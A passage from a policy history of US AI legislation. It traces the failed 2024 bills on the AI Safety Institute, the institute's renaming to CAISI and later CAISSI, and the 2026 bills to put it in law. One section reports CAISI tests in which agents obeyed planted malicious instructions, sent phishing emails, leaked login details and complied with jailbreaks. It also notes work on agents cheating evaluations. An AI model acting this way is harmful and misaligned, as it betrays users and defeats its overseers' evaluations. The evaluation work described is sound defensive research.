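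The last opportunity was the spending bill, which congressional leaders published on the evening of 17 December. It contained the TAKE IT DOWN Act, restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology and a task force on 6G networks. Axios' *Congress slips AI, China, competition bills into CR* (2024) reported that it left out the other AI bills. Elon Musk and then Trump attacked the bill, and Johnson withdrew it, according to Mediaite's *Schumer Calls on GOP ‘to Go Back to the Original Agreement’*. Trump complained of "giveaways" to Democrats and wanted most of the unrelated measures removed, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Congress instead passed a shorter bill that dropped the TAKE IT DOWN Act as well. Even if Cantwell and Young had got their legislation into the first spending bill, it would probably have been removed within days.

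### Three bills on the calendar

Cantwell did not formally report the bills until December. She reported the CREATE AI Act on 17 December, and it went onto the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for floor action, as number 721, according to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* (2024). S. 4178 followed on 18 December as number 725, twenty weeks after the committee's vote, with Section 304 still in the text. Cantwell's staff had said in July that there would be many chances to fix the legislation, but the committee's version never changed.

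She reported the VET AI Act the same day, as number 727. The text in the U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) no longer had NIST recommend qualifications for evaluators, leaving that question to an advisory committee. It also removed NIST's option to publish its guidelines as part of AISI's guidance, which made the bill less dependent on an institute with an uncertain future. The office of John Hickenlooper, the bill's sponsor, told Axios that it had already made minor changes to address concerns, though the bill was unlikely to advance that year.

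On 18 December the Senate also passed the NDAA, by 85 votes to 14. On 20 December John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called that day the last of the 118th Congress (Congressional Record, *118th Congress*, 2024). The three bills lapsed on 3 January without a floor vote in either chamber. Cantwell could hardly have expected votes on bills she reported that week. She did not explain why she reported them, but she may have wanted the committee's work on the record.

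### The bill that did become law

The committee had approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act at the same session, and that bill also ran out of time in December. Congress passed it the following spring, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists its sponsors as Cruz in the Senate and Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, in the House.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. S. 4178 required nothing of companies. If Republicans had objected only to regulation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act should have had more trouble than the other three bills, but it dealt with one familiar harm and had no connection to Biden's executive order. Cruz had presented it in July as the model for AI law. When he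 became chair of the Commerce Committee in January, he could schedule his own bill, and the sponsor of S. 4178 lost that power.

### Weighing the explanations

The best-documented cause is opposition from Cruz and a few other Republicans. Axios reported at the time that this opposition kept the bills out of the must-pass legislation, which fits everything Cruz did in committee. It is less clear how the opponents blocked the bills. If negotiators wanted the responsible committees to agree, as they had for the September package, Cruz could have kept AISI out by withholding his agreement. This explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

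The election strengthened Cruz's position. Schumer had an obvious interest in blaming it, but Axios had described the same Republican incentive to wait a month earlier, before Schumer complained. A Democratic victory would not have changed Cruz's mind, but he would have had less to gain from delay, and his colleagues would have had less reason to follow him.

Lack of time only partly explains why the bills died. Both chambers' committees had approved bills on AISI and NAIRR by mid-September, almost three months before the final NDAA. But there was too little time to pass the bills on their own. The Senate had used unanimous consent to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of AI-made intimate images sue, but Cruz's warning at the end of the July session made that route doubtful for the committee's bills. Schumer controlled the floor schedule and had become a cosponsor of S. 4178,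 but forcing a vote over objections would have taken days that he wanted for confirming judges, and the House would still have had to act.

There is little evidence that differences with the House or section 304 caused the institute's bill to fail. The CREATE AI Act failed too, even though committees in both chambers had approved it and it did not include section 304. Negotiators who disliked section 304 could have used the House's text for the institute, which had no such clause. NOTUS and Axios did not mention the section in their accounts of the year-end effort. Section 304 may have made some Democrats less eager to fight for S. 4178, but Schumer still put his name to the bill.

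## The institute's new name and purpose, and the bills' return

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which was the basis for most of AISI's tasks. AISI survived, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, those in their first year or two in a post. AISI was bound to have many of them because it was barely a year old.

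In March, NIST sent members of AISI's consortium a revised research agreement. WIRED reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to contribute, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI had helped organise the 2024 letters asking Congress to protect the institute.

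### The old mission and the new one

SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported at the time that the department published a list of priorities along with the name. The current list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has six points.

| | AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of AI models | Security of AI systems; help for industry in developing voluntary standards |
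| Work with companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests for cyber, biological and other national security risks | Tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| AI-generated content | Ways to authenticate it | Not listed |
| Outside researchers | Environments for testing emerging risks | Collaborative research with industry |
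| Foreign models | Not a separate task | Capabilities and adoption of rivals' systems; backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | A network of safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; US dominance of standards |

The word "safety" disappeared from the list as well as the name. Much of the testing work stayed, and CAISI kept AISI's role as companies' main government contact for testing. The change was less abrupt than the new name suggests, because the Senate substitute of July 2024 had already dropped much of the safety language.

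Lutnick presented the change as relief for companies, saying that officials had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But AISI's standards were voluntary and had not directly limited anyone.

The word "demonstrable" is a problem in a testing mission because officials often cannot demonstrate a risk until someone has tested for it. The three listed examples follow "such as", so CAISI could study other risks. But the list does not include AI systems escaping human control, which had become a prominent public worry by autumn 2026.

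### CAISI's work

CAISI has used its new mandate to evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks measured ability in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and others measured how easily an attacker could misuse a model.

In one security test, evaluators gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to process. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards,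 the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These large differences are useful to anyone choosing a model. AISI could have run the same security tests, but CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is part of its new mission. Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An agency that must both measure rival countries' products and promote its own country's should expect questions about its choice of tests, even when the measurements are sound.

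CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. NIST also lists joint work with Britain's institute, an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing, and papers on the statistics of model testing. CAISI has also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, work that would also have fit the old institute's purpose.

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: AI adoption across the American economy, an international environment favourable to American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Two months later, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, almost a year after the institute itself was renamed. The new NIST AI Consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium,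 Invites New Members* (2026).

CAISI also continued AISI's agreements with developers. AISI had signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

### A small office moves towards the White House

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the name does not mean the centre works only on systems far beyond human ability.

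ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, the same as AISI had in 2024 and about an eighth of what Britain's institute receives. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November. Other staff had also left.

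The White House has meanwhile taken a larger part in running the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

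Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or suppress findings on cybersecurity or bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre is part of the administration's plans to test advanced models before release, so its advice would carry more weight in the White House, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it was independent.

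That makes publication more important. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its safety reports on certain AI systems, and in November ABC News said that it had stopped publishing its research. Either that report was too sweeping or the halt did not last, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August, and a draft guide under the CAISSI name that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The guide covers "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system, for example in building a weapon. But the evaluations of single models that NIST lists from the centre's own work since 2025 concern Chinese systems, so Americans can learn more from them about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about those of the models most Americans use.

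### The Senate bill under a new name

Todd Young reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act as S. 3952 on 26 February 2026, with Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper as cosponsors. The same four senators had introduced the 2024 bill. The new bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz had chaired since January 2025, with Cantwell as its senior Democrat.

The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) presented the bill as consistent with Trump's policy. It credited the president's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, and the department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. The bill would write CAISI's name into law but keep the mission set out in the 2024 substitute.

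The list of functions grew from seven to 17. Among the additions in the U.S. Senate text are:

- resources that federal agencies could use to run their own AI evaluations;
- safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats;
- a toolkit for dealing with cybersecurity incidents that involve AI;
- weaknesses in the supply chain for chips and other hardware;
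- data quality standards for training models on scientific data;
- a list of occupations that need AI training.

The weapons item matters most for safety, because the 2024 substitute dealt with those threats through the testbed programme rather than the institute's own list. Some of the other items look like favours to particular agencies and industries, and they would be a lot of work for an office with $10 million a year. The bill again named no sum for the office. It also dropped "reliable" from the 2024 substitute's description of the guidance as "reliable and secure".

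Section 304, the 2024 ban on federal agencies promoting certain equity and bias measures, is gone. Young gave no reason in his announcement, but Republicans needed the ban less by then. In the AI Action Plan, the administration had told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, so it was pursuing much the same aim without a statute. A later president could reverse that instruction. The audits of temporary fellows, formerly section 305, remain as section 303. Their survival suggests that others shared Cruz's concern about outsiders doing government work.

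### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House's 2024 bill, tried again in June 2026 with a new bill, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the vote, contains the same new name and funding figures, so the bill was almost certainly H.R. 9363.

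| | S. 3952 (Senate) | H.R. 9363 substitute (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Deadline for founding | 90 days after enactment | 60 days after enactment |
| Head | No separate director | A director, whom the Commerce Department must appoint within three months |
| Main work | Voluntary best practices, with a separate testbed programme | Evaluations of American and adversaries' systems; security; support for standards |
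| Money | No sum for the centre | $20 million a year |
| Special expert hires | NIST-wide cap of 30 | Up to 15 for the centre |
| Companies' information | Confidential; only the company and the centre may see it | Confidential; no government may use it to regulate the company |
| Power to regulate | None | None |
| End date | None for the centre; 7 years for the testbeds | 5 years after enactment |

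Obernolte himself called the funding "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on technical experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill, and promised to settle the figure later. Even the lower sum would be twice what Congress had provided for 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate it.

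The drafting shows some haste. If Congress enacted the bill in 2026, a five-year limit would end the centre's authority early in fiscal year 2032, although the bill authorises money through that year. The amendment also puts the old name, "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", into the law's table of contents.

H.R. 9363 partly addresses the White House's complaint about coordination. It would include the centre's director in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre would stay in NIST, though the Commerce Secretary could study whether it should become a separate agency within the department. Publishing evaluations would be optional, so a director could legally withhold them. Both bills would now force the administration to change the centre's name again.

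### The other two bills from 2024

Obernolte reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2025 as H.R. 2385. It had not advanced by February 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill of his that would write the same research resource, NAIRR, into law. He argued that without it, rising computing costs might confine advanced research to large companies.

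NAIRR also began under the revoked order, but it has continued without a statute. Kelley (2026) reported in September, in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, that the foundation is setting up a new centre to give researchers more access to computing power. An executive programme can therefore outlast a change of party if the new administration likes it, and subsidised computing attracts fewer opponents than an office for AI safety.

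Obernolte also put CAISI and NAIRR into a larger draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would override many state AI laws for three years and includes provisions on the safety of the most advanced models, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A larger package could help the two smaller measures pass Congress, but it could also draw two bills with almost no declared opponents into a fight over states' powers.

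The VET AI Act, which concerns guidelines for outside evaluators, has not become law, and none of the bills that Roll Call listed from the June session was equivalent to it. The closest bill would direct NIST to test ways of documenting AI models and to track the models' flaws. S. 3952 keeps the 2024 aim of encouraging a "third-party ecosystem" but would not provide the detailed guidelines for evaluators.

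### Cantwell's framework and the end of the Congress

The plan Cantwell published on 7 October 2026 gives outside evaluators a much larger role. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for NIST to write enforceable safety standards for the most advanced models, and for independent auditors to confirm that a model meets them before its developer may release it. Government and outside experts would continue testing the model afterward. Developers would have to disclose risks and report serious incidents.

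In July 2024 Cantwell defended a bill that put no requirements on companies, and she cited everyday AI threats. Her later framework covers loss of human control, AI systems that improve themselves, and agents that escape secure test environments. Only seven months before the framework, she had sponsored S. 3952, which relied on voluntary standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) linked the shift to safety concerns that had grown sharply in recent months.

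Cantwell's proposal also partly supports Cruz's earlier warning that NIST's voluntary guidance would lead to binding rules. But he had feared that agencies would impose them without Congress, while she wants Congress to pass them. The framework has no legislative text, and her staff have not decided how to enforce it. A committee aide told Roll Call that civil or criminal penalties were possible.

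Cruz's position has also shifted a little. He recently said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, and that a federal standard should deal with the growing number of state laws. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, is working on his own AI bill without Cantwell.

By early December 2026 none of the bills to codify the centre or NAIRR had become law, and no floor vote on them had been reported. The last reported action on S. 3952 was its referral to Cruz's committee in February, and the last on the two House bills was the committee votes in June. The Obernolte-Trahan package was a draft, and Cantwell's framework was a statement of principles. Democrats won both chambers in November (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026), so Cantwell could chair the committee again from January. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse,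 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
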